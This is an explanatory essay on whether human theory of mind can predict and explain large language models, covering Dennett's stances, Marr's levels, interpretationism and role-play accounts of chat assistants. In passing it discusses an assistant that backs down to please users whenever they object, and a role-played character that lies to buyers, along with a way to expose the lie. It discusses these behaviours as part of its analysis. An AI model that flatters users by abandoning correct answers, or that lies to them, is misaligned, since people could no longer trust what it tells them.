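# Does Human Theory of Mind Work on Large Language Models? Psychological and Mechanistic Ways of Predicting and Explaining Them

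## Background: theory of mind, the three stances and how a chat assistant is made

Theory of mind is the human capacity to attribute mental states to others and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), an observer knows that Steve wants a banana and that he believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. The observer can then explain why Steve has just gone out, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. Folk psychology is the everyday vocabulary (belief, desire, intention, emotion, character) and the rules of thumb that go with this capacity. People use it on one another all day, mostly without noticing, and it generally works.

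Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they underlie chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They converse much as people do, but they have no body and acquired their abilities very differently. Researchers disagree about how far folk psychology can predict and explain these systems, and about when it is better to look at the network's workings or its training. Whether language models can themselves work out what people think is a separate question. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found the evidence on it mixed. For instance, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that this 2024 model approximated human judgements on one simple task but failed a logically equivalent one.

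Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for the boiling point of ethanol, reads "about 78 °C", and suspects the figure is too low. Before typing "That's wrong", the user would like to know how the assistant will respond. A changed answer is useful evidence about the boiling point if the assistant changes its answer only when it has made a mistake, but not if it does so whenever someone objects.

The user might think about the assistant as they would a colleague, and wonder whether it believes the figure and whether it cares more about being right or being agreeable. This is a mentalistic model, which predicts a system by attributing beliefs, goals or traits to it, whether or not it really has them. The user might instead treat the objection as further input to a computation, and consider what text the network is likely to produce after a question, an answer and the words "That's wrong". This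 is the beginning of a mechanistic model, which predicts a system from its parts and their causal interactions, here the computations inside the network.

People already talk about gadgets as if they had minds. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the examples of a watch that doesn't realise the clocks have changed and a phone that thinks it is in the car park. The paper treats such talk as harmless shorthand, because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to do better next time. But a user who tells a chat assistant that it is wrong is asking it to do better, and expects the correction to have an effect.

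### How people read minds

Psychologists and philosophers call the use of theory of mind "mindreading" and have several rival accounts of how people do it. The accounts matter here because each requires something different of the target.

According to theory-theory, people have a tacit psychological theory made up of laws that connect mental states with what a person perceives and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. According to the law of the practical syllogism, someone who desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will achieve it will, other things being equal, decide to perform that action. According to the law of sight, someone with working eyes who stands in front of an object and looks towards it in good conditions will see it. Some theory-theorists think that children build this theory as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses,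 while others think that its core is innate.

Theory-theory requires the laws to be true of the target. The law of sight doesn't apply to a system that only receives text, but the practical syllogism doesn't mention organs, so it would apply to anything that had something like desires and beliefs. If the scientist version is right, a person who spends enough time with language models could learn new laws for them. An innate theory would presumably be harder to amend.

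Simulation theorists think that people need much less stored knowledge. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses their own decision-making to choose a move, and predicts that the opponent will make it. Stich and Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of forecasting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. One is to calculate from aerodynamic theory. The other, which corresponds to simulation, is to build a model and test it, with the predictor's own mind serving as the model.

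Simulation therefore needs a target that resembles the predictor. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind can only draw on what they know of physics, so their "simulation" is really theory. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, two leading simulation theorists, agreed that a theory must guide the simulation when the target is radically different, as a bridge is, but replied that the predictor can simply run the same process when the target is relevantly similar. A language model is hard to place on this scale because it learned from human writing but does not run on a human brain. People who simulate others also tend to attribute their own thoughts to them, because they start from their own state of mind and must make an effort to suppress it. For example, a user who would feel embarrassed at a correction and go back to check may expect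 the assistant to do the same.

On a third account, people assume that the target is rational and work out what it ought to do, given what it wants and knows. This works if the predictor can identify the target's goals and information and the target chooses reasonably well given them, even if it lacks human feelings or a human brain. Natural selection gives some reason to assume that animals choose well in this sense. Training might give a similar reason for language models, but what training rewards may not be the goal that a user would naturally attribute to the model.

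Many researchers now favour hybrids of theory and simulation. A user can also switch between methods during a conversation, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one failed.

### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) turned the assumption of rationality into a general method of prediction and described it alongside two others. His example was a person playing chess against a computer and wanting to know its next move.

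From the physical stance, the player predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player could in principle trace the input energies through the circuits until the machine printed its reply, but the work would be pointless. People keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

Using the design stance, the player predicts the machine's moves from what its makers built it to do. Someone who has the program can work out the same move by following its instructions by hand. The player can describe the machine coarsely (a part that generates strategies, a part that tests their consequences) or in detail, down to single transistors, but always assumes that each part does its job, so the prediction fails when something breaks.

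A player who takes the intentional stance predicts the machine's moves from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its place would have. The player assumes it has goals, such as checkmate and protecting its pieces, and information about the board, perhaps including the fact that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead. The player then works out the best move given those goals and that information, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance.

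The intentional stance usually narrows the possibilities without yielding a single answer. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. Predictions can also fail because the player misjudges the machine's goals or information, or is too weak at chess to find the best move. The program may also have a flaw, which the player cannot foresee while assuming that it has none.

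Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 he left open whether the machine "really" has beliefs, because the player makes the same calculation whatever they call the machine's information. He later argued that anyone who doesn't use the intentional stance misses real patterns in behaviour.

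### How a chat assistant is made

A chess program of that period was a set of instructions that people had written. A language model is a network of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. The strengths of those connections are the model's parameters, which often number in the billions, and developers do not set them by hand.

The model handles text in tokens, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines as words or parts of words. The network turns the tokens into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At the end, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps many times to produce a long reply.

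In the first and largest phase of training, developers train the network to predict each token in a very large amount of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question about ethanol, the model may answer it, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

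Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the network further on examples of good conversations and on its own replies, which people or other models have scored. For some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, software can check and score the replies. This training adjusts the same parameters that the first phase set. Afterwards the model normally writes as the Assistant, the character that users of a chat product talk to, but it can still write as other characters, or personas.

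When a user opens a conversation, the model works from the text in its context window, the limited stretch of tokens that it can take into account at once. This holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. An instance is a model together with the particular text now in its context window. One model serves a great many instances at the same time, and in ordinary use its parameters do not change while it talks. A user who writes "That's wrong" therefore alters one instance, and the user in the next conversation meets a model that has learned nothing from the exchange. (Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, which changes the text and leaves the parameters alone.)

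So someone making a mechanistic forecast about the ethanol question can use what usually follows an objection in human writing, which replies scored well in post-training, and the rest of the context window. In a research setting, they can also use the model's activations.

This history makes the design stance hard to apply in full. The developers know what they trained the model for, and a user can often predict its behavior from that purpose, much as people predict what an alarm clock will do from its dial. But nobody has a plan of the model's working parts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell what any single parameter is for, or what procedure produces a network's decisions.

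### Marr's levels, and prediction versus explanation

Researchers who want to identify the procedure often use three levels of analysis from the study of vision, which Marr (1982) introduced with the example of a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, which is right because shoppers expect that the order of the goods makes no difference, that buying nothing costs nothing, and that returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes between them. For instance, it might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying as needed. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on quite different hardware.

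Marr's levels don't quite match Dennett's stances. A predictor chooses whichever stance gives good predictions with a manageable amount of effort, and may ignore the others. Marr held that nobody understands an information-processing device completely without all three levels, a position that Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. Using Marr's levels also doesn't require assuming that the device has beliefs or desires, so we can explain how the cash register adds without supposing that it wants to.

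The algorithmic level also differs from the design stance. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, imagine a man who asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and hears Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He may decide that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan. Or he may suppose that one part of the system turned his voice into the wrong text and passed it to another part, which searched for the song. This second explanation refers to internal representations, things inside the speaker that stand for his request, which Dennett's design stance does not ascribe. Larghi and Datteri therefore count both explanations as mentalistic. But the second is a rough mechanistic model in the sense defined above, because it describes parts and what passes between them without beliefs, goals or traits.

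Ku and colleagues recommend starting at the computational level for language models, because people chose the training objective and know exactly what it is. They describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Still, someone relying on folk psychology would hardly have expected the result, since a person who can count to 30 can also count to 29.

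The example also shows that a prediction can succeed while much of the explanation is missing. McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern of errors without knowing how the network counts. Dennett makes the general point with astrology. If horoscopes did predict some people's lives, we would still want to know why they worked. Hu and colleagues give a comparable case in multiplication, where a system that looks up every product in a table can give the same answers as one that calculates them. Someone who inferred from these answers that the table-based system calculates would predict it correctly until it is given a pair of numbers missing from the table.

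An explanation can also fail to give useful predictions. A complete physical account of the chess computer would explain every move but be useless to its opponent. Likewise, a researcher might identify activations that make an apology more likely but be unable to predict whether the assistant will apologise in the next conversation, where many other factors also affect its response.

Someone who has repeatedly watched an assistant back down, and attributes this to eagerness to please, may predict quite well when it will back down again. A developer who wants the assistant to stand by correct answers has to know what causes the behaviour. If post-training gave agreeable replies higher scores, the developer needs to change the scoring. Rewriting a line in the company's standing instructions is enough if that line is the cause.

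## Philosophical arguments for applying human psychology to a system that talks but has no body

A developer who wants to fix an over-agreeable assistant has to find the cause, but most users only want to know what it will do next. Several philosophers argue that folk psychology is usually the best tool for that. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, compare a language model with a Mars rover. Engineers who want to land the rover need a physical model of it. People who want something from a language model usually do better by thinking about what it knows and what it expects, as they would with a person. Combined with points that other writers make, the argument runs as follows:

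1. A chat assistant acts almost entirely through language.
2. Its developers fitted its outputs to what people say.
3. Its operators can swap the hardware without changing its behaviour.
4. A full account of its computations is too large for anyone to reason with.
5. So a social model, which treats the assistant as a speaker with beliefs and goals, predicts it more cheaply than a physical model does.

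### How well the steps hold up

Some assistants can now search the web or run programs, but they do this by writing commands, so nearly everything they do is still text that someone could read. This favours a social model, since people have a lifetime of practice at interpreting speakers. But Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that human talk is connected to much else that people do. We learn what a person wants partly by watching what they do after they speak. When an assistant writes that it would love to help, we have much less other behaviour to check this against.

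Language models are trained to fit human language, which is a reason to expect humanlike replies. But the training text shows what people write, which is only a rough guide to how they think, and it comes from a great many different people, although post-training narrows the range. Models also pick up features of text that no speaker cares about, as GPT-4's letter-counting errors showed, and a simple mechanistic model was a better guide to those errors than human psychology.

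A company can move a model from one make of chip to another, and users will see the same behaviour, apart from small rounding differences that occasionally change which token is chosen. So the physics of the chip is the wrong level at which to predict an assistant. This doesn't show that the right level is psychological, because a spreadsheet also runs on different kinds of computer, and nobody predicts its totals by attributing beliefs to it.

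The premise about size is also true of brains. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* likens human behaviour to weather and traffic, and argues that people who explain one another can't typically be trying to find the correct causal model, because that would be too hard. But the weather comparison weakens the argument from complexity to psychology, since forecasters can't follow every molecule of air either and manage with simplified physics. Researchers can simplify a mechanistic model of a language model too. The prediction about letter counting, for example, needed one fact about training and no parameters. Researchers can even use the whole computation without understanding it, by running the same model on the same text and reading the result, though each run answers only one question.

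The steps therefore show that predicting with a social model takes less work than using physics or tracing the whole computation, but not that it beats every simple mechanistic rule. Its advantage is clearest where the content of a conversation matters, as in a small test by Frankish. He asked GPT-3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town Sally should visit if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see where he married. Every answer was consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted this without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. From the design stance, a person could predict only that the replies would be appropriate, as they could for a model trained on a language they can't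 read.

Someone who predicts the same answers by asking what text would sensibly come next has to reason in the same way as someone who attributes the belief. To work out what sensibly follows the question about Sally, they would have to reason from the fact about Balzac. The test was informal and the model is old. In another trial, the model's output had Balzac marrying in Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

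### What mindreading loses without a body

Several of the cues people use to understand one another are missing when they talk to a chat assistant. People follow a person's gaze to tell what that person has noticed, but a chat assistant has no eyes. They also infer intentions from movement. In an example from van Dijk and colleagues, an onlooker sees a woman running towards a bus stop, concludes that she wants to catch the bus, and expects her to wave to the driver. Typed text also lacks tone of voice, facial expression and gesture. A pause is hard to interpret too, because the servers may be busy.

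Bodily needs also help an observer predict what a creature will want before it has done anything. Frankish gives the example of a dehydrated animal that can see a pool. An observer using Dennett's method attributes to it a desire to drink and a belief about where the water is, and predicts that it will go there. Hunger makes people look for food, and pain makes them keep a burnt hand away from the stove. A language model has no such needs, so an observer has to infer its goals from its training, its instructions and its past behavior.

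People who apply human psychology to a model are likely to make mistakes when it talks as if it had a body. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) describes how Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius said that it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Customers would have had very good reason to expect a delivery if a human shopkeeper had said this, but Claudius had no body with which to make one.

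The lack of a body makes one thing easier. To tell what a colleague believes about a meeting, one has to guess what she heard and how much she remembers. An instance's information about its situation is a text, and anyone who can read the whole context window knows exactly what it has been told. (Ordinary users usually can't see the company's standing instructions, but they can see the rest of the conversation.)

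### What an observer who knew only the physics would miss

Dennett's *True Believers* argues that a social model captures real patterns that even perfect physical prediction would miss. Dennett imagined Martians who think only in terms of physics and can predict human beings molecule by molecule. A Martian watching a stockbroker order some shares could foresee every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the Martian would not see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way.

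Dennett added a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and is astonished that the human managed without one.

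Someone who knew only the arithmetic inside GPT-3.5 would be in the Martian's position. Each question about Balzac sets off a different computation. They could calculate every answer, token by token, without seeing why the same town comes up in answers about the bride and about Sally's trip.

But Dennett's Martian uses only physics, whereas researchers who study a network's internals can also look for higher-level regularities, such as a pattern of activations that recurs whenever Berdychiv is relevant. If they found one, they would have captured the same regularity as folk psychology, but in mechanistic terms. Dennett's argument gives good reason to look for patterns above the level of physics, but it doesn't show that folk psychology is the only way to describe them.

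### Interpretationism

Interpretationists go further than Dennett's contest requires. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them, together with rationality, predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge "well enough" by whether the predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, because nobody can tell when the apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. A desire for coffee is a better explanation of why someone drinks it, since it also predicts that they will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that produced canned replies, fails the test because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than treating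 it as a thinker.

Lederman and Mahowald believe that language models do much better. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of training data and parameters would be correct, but nobody could use it to predict the next answer. It is far easier to explain the answers by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu and has general beliefs about history professors. Attributing beliefs can work even when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably also put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs. They can tolerate occasional lapses, just as they accept that people have beliefs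 even though beliefs don't explain shivering or slips of the tongue.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of this view that they call objective interpretationism. They compare beliefs with tectonic plates, which they say exist if and only if the best explanation of geologists' data includes them. In psychology the data are behaviour, so on their view ChatGPT really has beliefs and desires if the best theory of its behaviour includes them, even if the network has no separate structure for each belief. A critic could reply that geologists take plates to be solid things that push against one another and cause earthquakes, while it is harder to see how a belief with no structure of its own could cause anything.

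Interpretationism is also often criticized for attributing beliefs too readily, since some versions seem to imply that even a thermometer has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but very limited ones. In his view, it cannot tell rooms from boilers, so it believes only that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to chess, whereas a language model's cover almost any subject that people write about, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions.

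Representationalists reject this approach. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that they take a belief to be an inner state that carries information, can be true or false, and can cause behaviour. On this view, successfully predicting a system's behaviour is only a clue that it has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find robust evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Some theories set stricter conditions. Shevlin cites one that requires evidence against a belief to put the believer in an unpleasant state, and he doubts that language models would meet such conditions.

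A user can predict an assistant's behavior without settling this dispute, because even a representationalist who denies that the assistant has beliefs can use talk of beliefs as a tool. The dispute matters more when circumstances change. Predictions should carry over to unfamiliar situations if they succeed because the network contains states that work like beliefs, but they may fail if they succeed only because the model's text resembles the text of people who had beliefs, and the new situation is one where that resemblance ends.

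### Models that coin new names

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from meaning. They first make the best case they can for the view that a language model is like a library, which passes on human writing and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its words trace back to an author who referred to him. A model's words also trace back to human writers, and training on intelligible text leads it to combine them intelligibly, so even a new sentence could get its meaning from people.

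New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", plausibly Robespierre, who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. If the name was new, nobody in the training data had used it for him, so it could not have inherited its reference from them. In a stronger case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before. On a standard theory, a speaker introduces a name by intending it to refer to something. If models have intentions, the theory covers these cases as it stands.

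Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each group of people who might supply the intention behind a model's words. The people who scored replies in post-training are unlikely to supply it, because Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task as well. The model's creators are not much better candidates. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model to chat, it would be odd if only the second model's names referred to anything. The user's intentions can't be essential, since a random process might have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate, but they imagine a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, although the frog has not said anything in English. *Does ChatGPT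 refer with Names?* instead uses design intention to explain how a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

The simplest reply to Lederman and Mahowald's argument is to deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and they have some sympathy with a reply of this kind. Their argument rests on an intuition about reference, so it is only moderate evidence that models have intentions. Still, a reader who takes the name to stand for Robespierre can predict, unlike one who sees only an unfamiliar string of tokens, that the model will probably say Arras if asked where Starlight was born.

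### "It is just predicting tokens"

Some computer scientists would reject all these arguments because they think a language model only predicts the next token. Michael Wooldridge has called such a model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think, and Gary Marcus describes language models as little more than autocomplete on steroids.

Shevlin uses Marr's levels of analysis to reply that a complete account of a system at one level doesn't make accounts at other levels redundant. For example, describing the nerve cells in the skin doesn't compete with explaining what sensing temperature is for. So the fact that a model multiplies matrices has little bearing on whether it has beliefs. If a lower-level description were enough to rule out beliefs, people wouldn't have any either, because neuroscientists can describe brains in terms of cells.

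Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, say that the objection that models just predict tokens rests on a plain fallacy. Models do predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that this is all they do, any more than it follows from Michael Jordan's being a basketball player that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a better version of the objection, which says that token prediction fully explains everything a model does. They answer that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding out of what has to be explained has assumed the conclusion. Van Dijk and colleagues add that a simple training goal doesn't limit what a network learns in order to meet it. For instance, networks trained only on lists of moves in a board game recovered the state of the board.

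These replies show that a psychological description is possible, but they don't show that it is correct. A cash register can also be described at several levels, but it has no beliefs at any of them. The description in terms of tokens can also still be useful. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model may pass a logic test by exploiting an accidental pattern in its training data. In that case, facts about the data will predict its next mistake better than its supposed beliefs will.

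### Shallow and deep concepts

Shevlin thinks the objection about tokens contains one useful insight, that some mental concepts depend on a system's machinery. He calls these concepts deep, and he calls concepts shallow if they apply mainly because of what a system does, whatever its machinery. His example is people who report having no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotated objects. We say they solve the puzzles without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, so the concept of imagery must include something about how the mind does the task.

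Nausea and pain are deep because they involve particular bodily functions and brain networks. Belief and desire are relatively shallow. For example, if a colleague buys a lottery ticket every week, we can say that she wants to win without having a view about her neurons. Shevlin concedes that the distinction is partly about words. Similarly, we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim because of how English uses those verbs, not because of how fluids behave.

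The distinction is still useful for predicting a language model, because deep concepts include expectations about what a body will do. A nauseous person will refuse dinner and may leave the room, but a model will do neither. Someone who believes that ethanol boils at 78 °C will say so when asked, use the figure in a calculation and object to a different one, and a model can do all of this in text.

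Shevlin also worries about what models say of their own feelings. If a colleague responded to "That's wrong" with "I feel terrible about that," it would be good evidence of a feeling. But developers trained the assistant's model on human writing, which is full of such sentences, so we should expect it to produce them whether or not it feels anything. This differs from the objection about tokens, because a system can multiply matrices and have beliefs at the same time. Here, training and a present feeling are possible causes of the same sentence, and once training explains it, there is little reason to add the feeling. People also learn to talk about feelings from others, but they do so while living among them with bodies of their own.

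The case for attributing a belief about where Balzac married rested on the model's answers to many different questions fitting together, not on the model saying "I believe". This worry therefore doesn't undermine it, even though the training text presumably also contained the place of the wedding. So a user can expect an emotional apology from the assistant without expecting the behavior that the emotion would lead to in a person, such as avoiding the user next week.

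### A complete mind or a player of one game

Philosophers who attribute some mental states to language models still disagree about how far to go. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understands and answers questions, and infer other mental states from these. In their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and whatever it knows it also believes. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They offer these links as strong evidence, not as definitions, much as we conclude that Jones is the murderer when we find him standing over a corpse with a knife, although he might be innocent. They don't think ChatGPT's lack of hunger undermines their view, because a person with a medical condition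 that prevented hunger would still be a person.

Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a mindless object, and they would put the success rate well above 99%. Even ELIZA didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who was unknowingly typing to it lost patience after four of its sentences.

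But people achieved this success rate in a world where almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Being right about things that couldn't converse doesn't show that people can tell whether a chatbot has a mind. Shevlin points out that companies now design chatbots to use first-person pronouns and emotive language so that users respond to them as they would to a person. Cappelen and Dever consider whether we are only good at recognising other people, and reply that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This is evidence that we attribute minds readily, but not that we do so accurately. Cappelen and Dever also note that people have spent far longer with current models than anyone spent with ELIZA. That much contact would certainly expose canned replies, but it is less clear that it would expose a mindless system trained on human conversation.

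The links between mental states also need checking, because we know them from people. Cappelen and Dever infer that if Claude knows the capital of Spain, it will answer other questions about geography. That is reasonable, but a similar prediction about GPT-4's counting would have been wrong. They also describe ChatGPT admitting its mistake and thanking a user who corrects it about who wrote a book. The user in their example is right, so an assistant that agreed with every objection would have behaved the same way.

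Frankish attributes millions of beliefs to a language model but only one basic desire, which is to play the "chat game". In this game, text arrives from an unknown source, and the player must produce a reply that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares the model with a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without also supposing that it enjoys competing. People want to inform or warn one another because they are social creatures with needs, but a language model has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy. On Frankish's view, a model that appears to give advice is therefore only making a move in the game. Dennett's method also says to attribute no more than the predictions require, and we attribute more desires to humans because they do much besides talk.

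A desire to play the game predicts too little. When the user objects to the boiling point of ethanol, the assistant could cooperate by apologising or by politely standing by its figure. A desire to please or to be accurate would favour one of these replies, but a desire to play favours neither. Frankish allows instructions to modify the rules of the game, so he could say that different assistants play by different rules. But then the rules would explain what other people explain with desires. He also applies a stricter standard to desires than to beliefs, since he accepts beliefs because they are useful for prediction but rejects the desire to inform because the model has no needs. And his reason for attributing more desires to humans begins to apply to models too, now that some of them search the web, operate other software and work with other agents.

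## Philosophical arguments about whose mind is being modelled

A mentalistic model requires a bearer, the thing that has the beliefs and goals. With people, the bearer is usually obvious because each body has one memory and one fairly stable character. With a language model, it is often unclear which outputs a belief is supposed to explain. GPT-3.5 told Frankish in one trial that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and in another that he married in Paris. If the same bearer gave both replies, it contradicted itself or changed its mind. If each conversation has its own bearer, both may be consistent, but what the first one said is a poor basis for predicting what the second will say.

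Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. They point out that even someone who thinks a model's mind is only a useful fiction has to decide which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

### One network, two answers

The philosopher David Chalmers begins *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* with the many emails he has received from people who believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have brought out a conscious being. He calls this kind of character "Aura". Researchers can produce it deliberately by gradually asking a model to focus on its own experience. Beckmann and Butlin gave a conversation of this kind to the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B, then asked it "who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. In an ordinary conversation, the same network would normally say it is a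 language model.

The candidates for the bearer give different accounts of these two answers:

- If the bearer is the trained weights, a single subject has made both claims. Either it contradicts itself or it has no settled view of what it is, and neither possibility helps anyone to predict the next conversation.
- If the bearer is the instance, there are two subjects. One believes that it is a language model. The other presumably began with the same belief and changed its mind, so a user has to know what was said in a conversation to predict the answer.
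- If the bearer is the persona, the Assistant believes that it is a language model and Aura believes that it is conscious. A user who meets Aura again next month should expect the same claims.
- If there is no bearer, nobody believes either claim, and the network has simply continued two different texts in the way that such texts tend to go.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends something close to the last option. He argues that users are under the illusion that someone is present throughout the conversation. A data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply and one in Virginia the next, with only a transcript connecting them. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit, each of whom has read the notes. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer that a new doctor has different memories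 and habits, whereas the second data centre may be running an exact copy of the same model. To predict the next reply, a user only needs it to come from such a copy.

### Shanahan's warning

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* warns against unthinkingly applying to AI systems the intuitions people use with one another. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing the bare model (the network and its parameters) from the whole system a user talks to. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system, and gets the same reply, so she might well say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

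But Bob understands that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. He can also look at a map, consult a book or argue the point. The bare model only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan thinks treating this as knowledge of geography is a category mistake. Someone may know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact "that twinkle twinkle little" for them to know. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but Shanahan answers no for a system as simple as BOT, because it cannot take part in the practices people use to settle what is true.

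That answer is less convincing for an assistant that can search the web, run a calculation and correct itself. The distinction is still useful because "the model believes it" and "the assistant believes it" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

### Dialogue agents as role-players

BOT behaves like a conversational partner only because its developers put a hidden text in front of Alice's question. The text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges, and the network continues the text from there. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) therefore suggest that we describe a dialogue agent as playing the character in the text. We can then use all the vocabulary of folk psychology for the character without applying it literally to the network. *Can LLMs make trade-offs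 involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) interprets such statements as shorthand for statements about a fiction. For example, "LaMDA is in pain" (LaMDA was a Google chatbot) is acceptable as shorthand for "within the LaMDA fiction, LaMDA is in pain".

Under this proposal, when an assistant says something false, the character may be making things up, sincerely mistaken, or lying. Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling these apart by generating the reply many times. Invented answers will vary widely, while a sincere mistake will stay much the same. For example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as world champions. A lie may also stay the same across replies, but it should change with what the listener knows. A character who sells overpriced cars will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage,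 and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so an investigator can expose the lie by playing both buyers.

Describing a chatbot as playing a single character is sometimes too definite. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot only has to produce answers that fit the earlier ones, so if the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think roles work the same way. Early in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text, and each new line rules some of them out.

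They note that a chatbot could overcome this by recording its object in a hidden monologue, and many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply. Their paper is also about base models, and they say it is unclear how well the metaphor still applies after further training. In later work, Anthropic researchers proposed the persona selection model, in which post-training makes one character, the Assistant, much more likely than the rest.

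### Whether a role needs an actor

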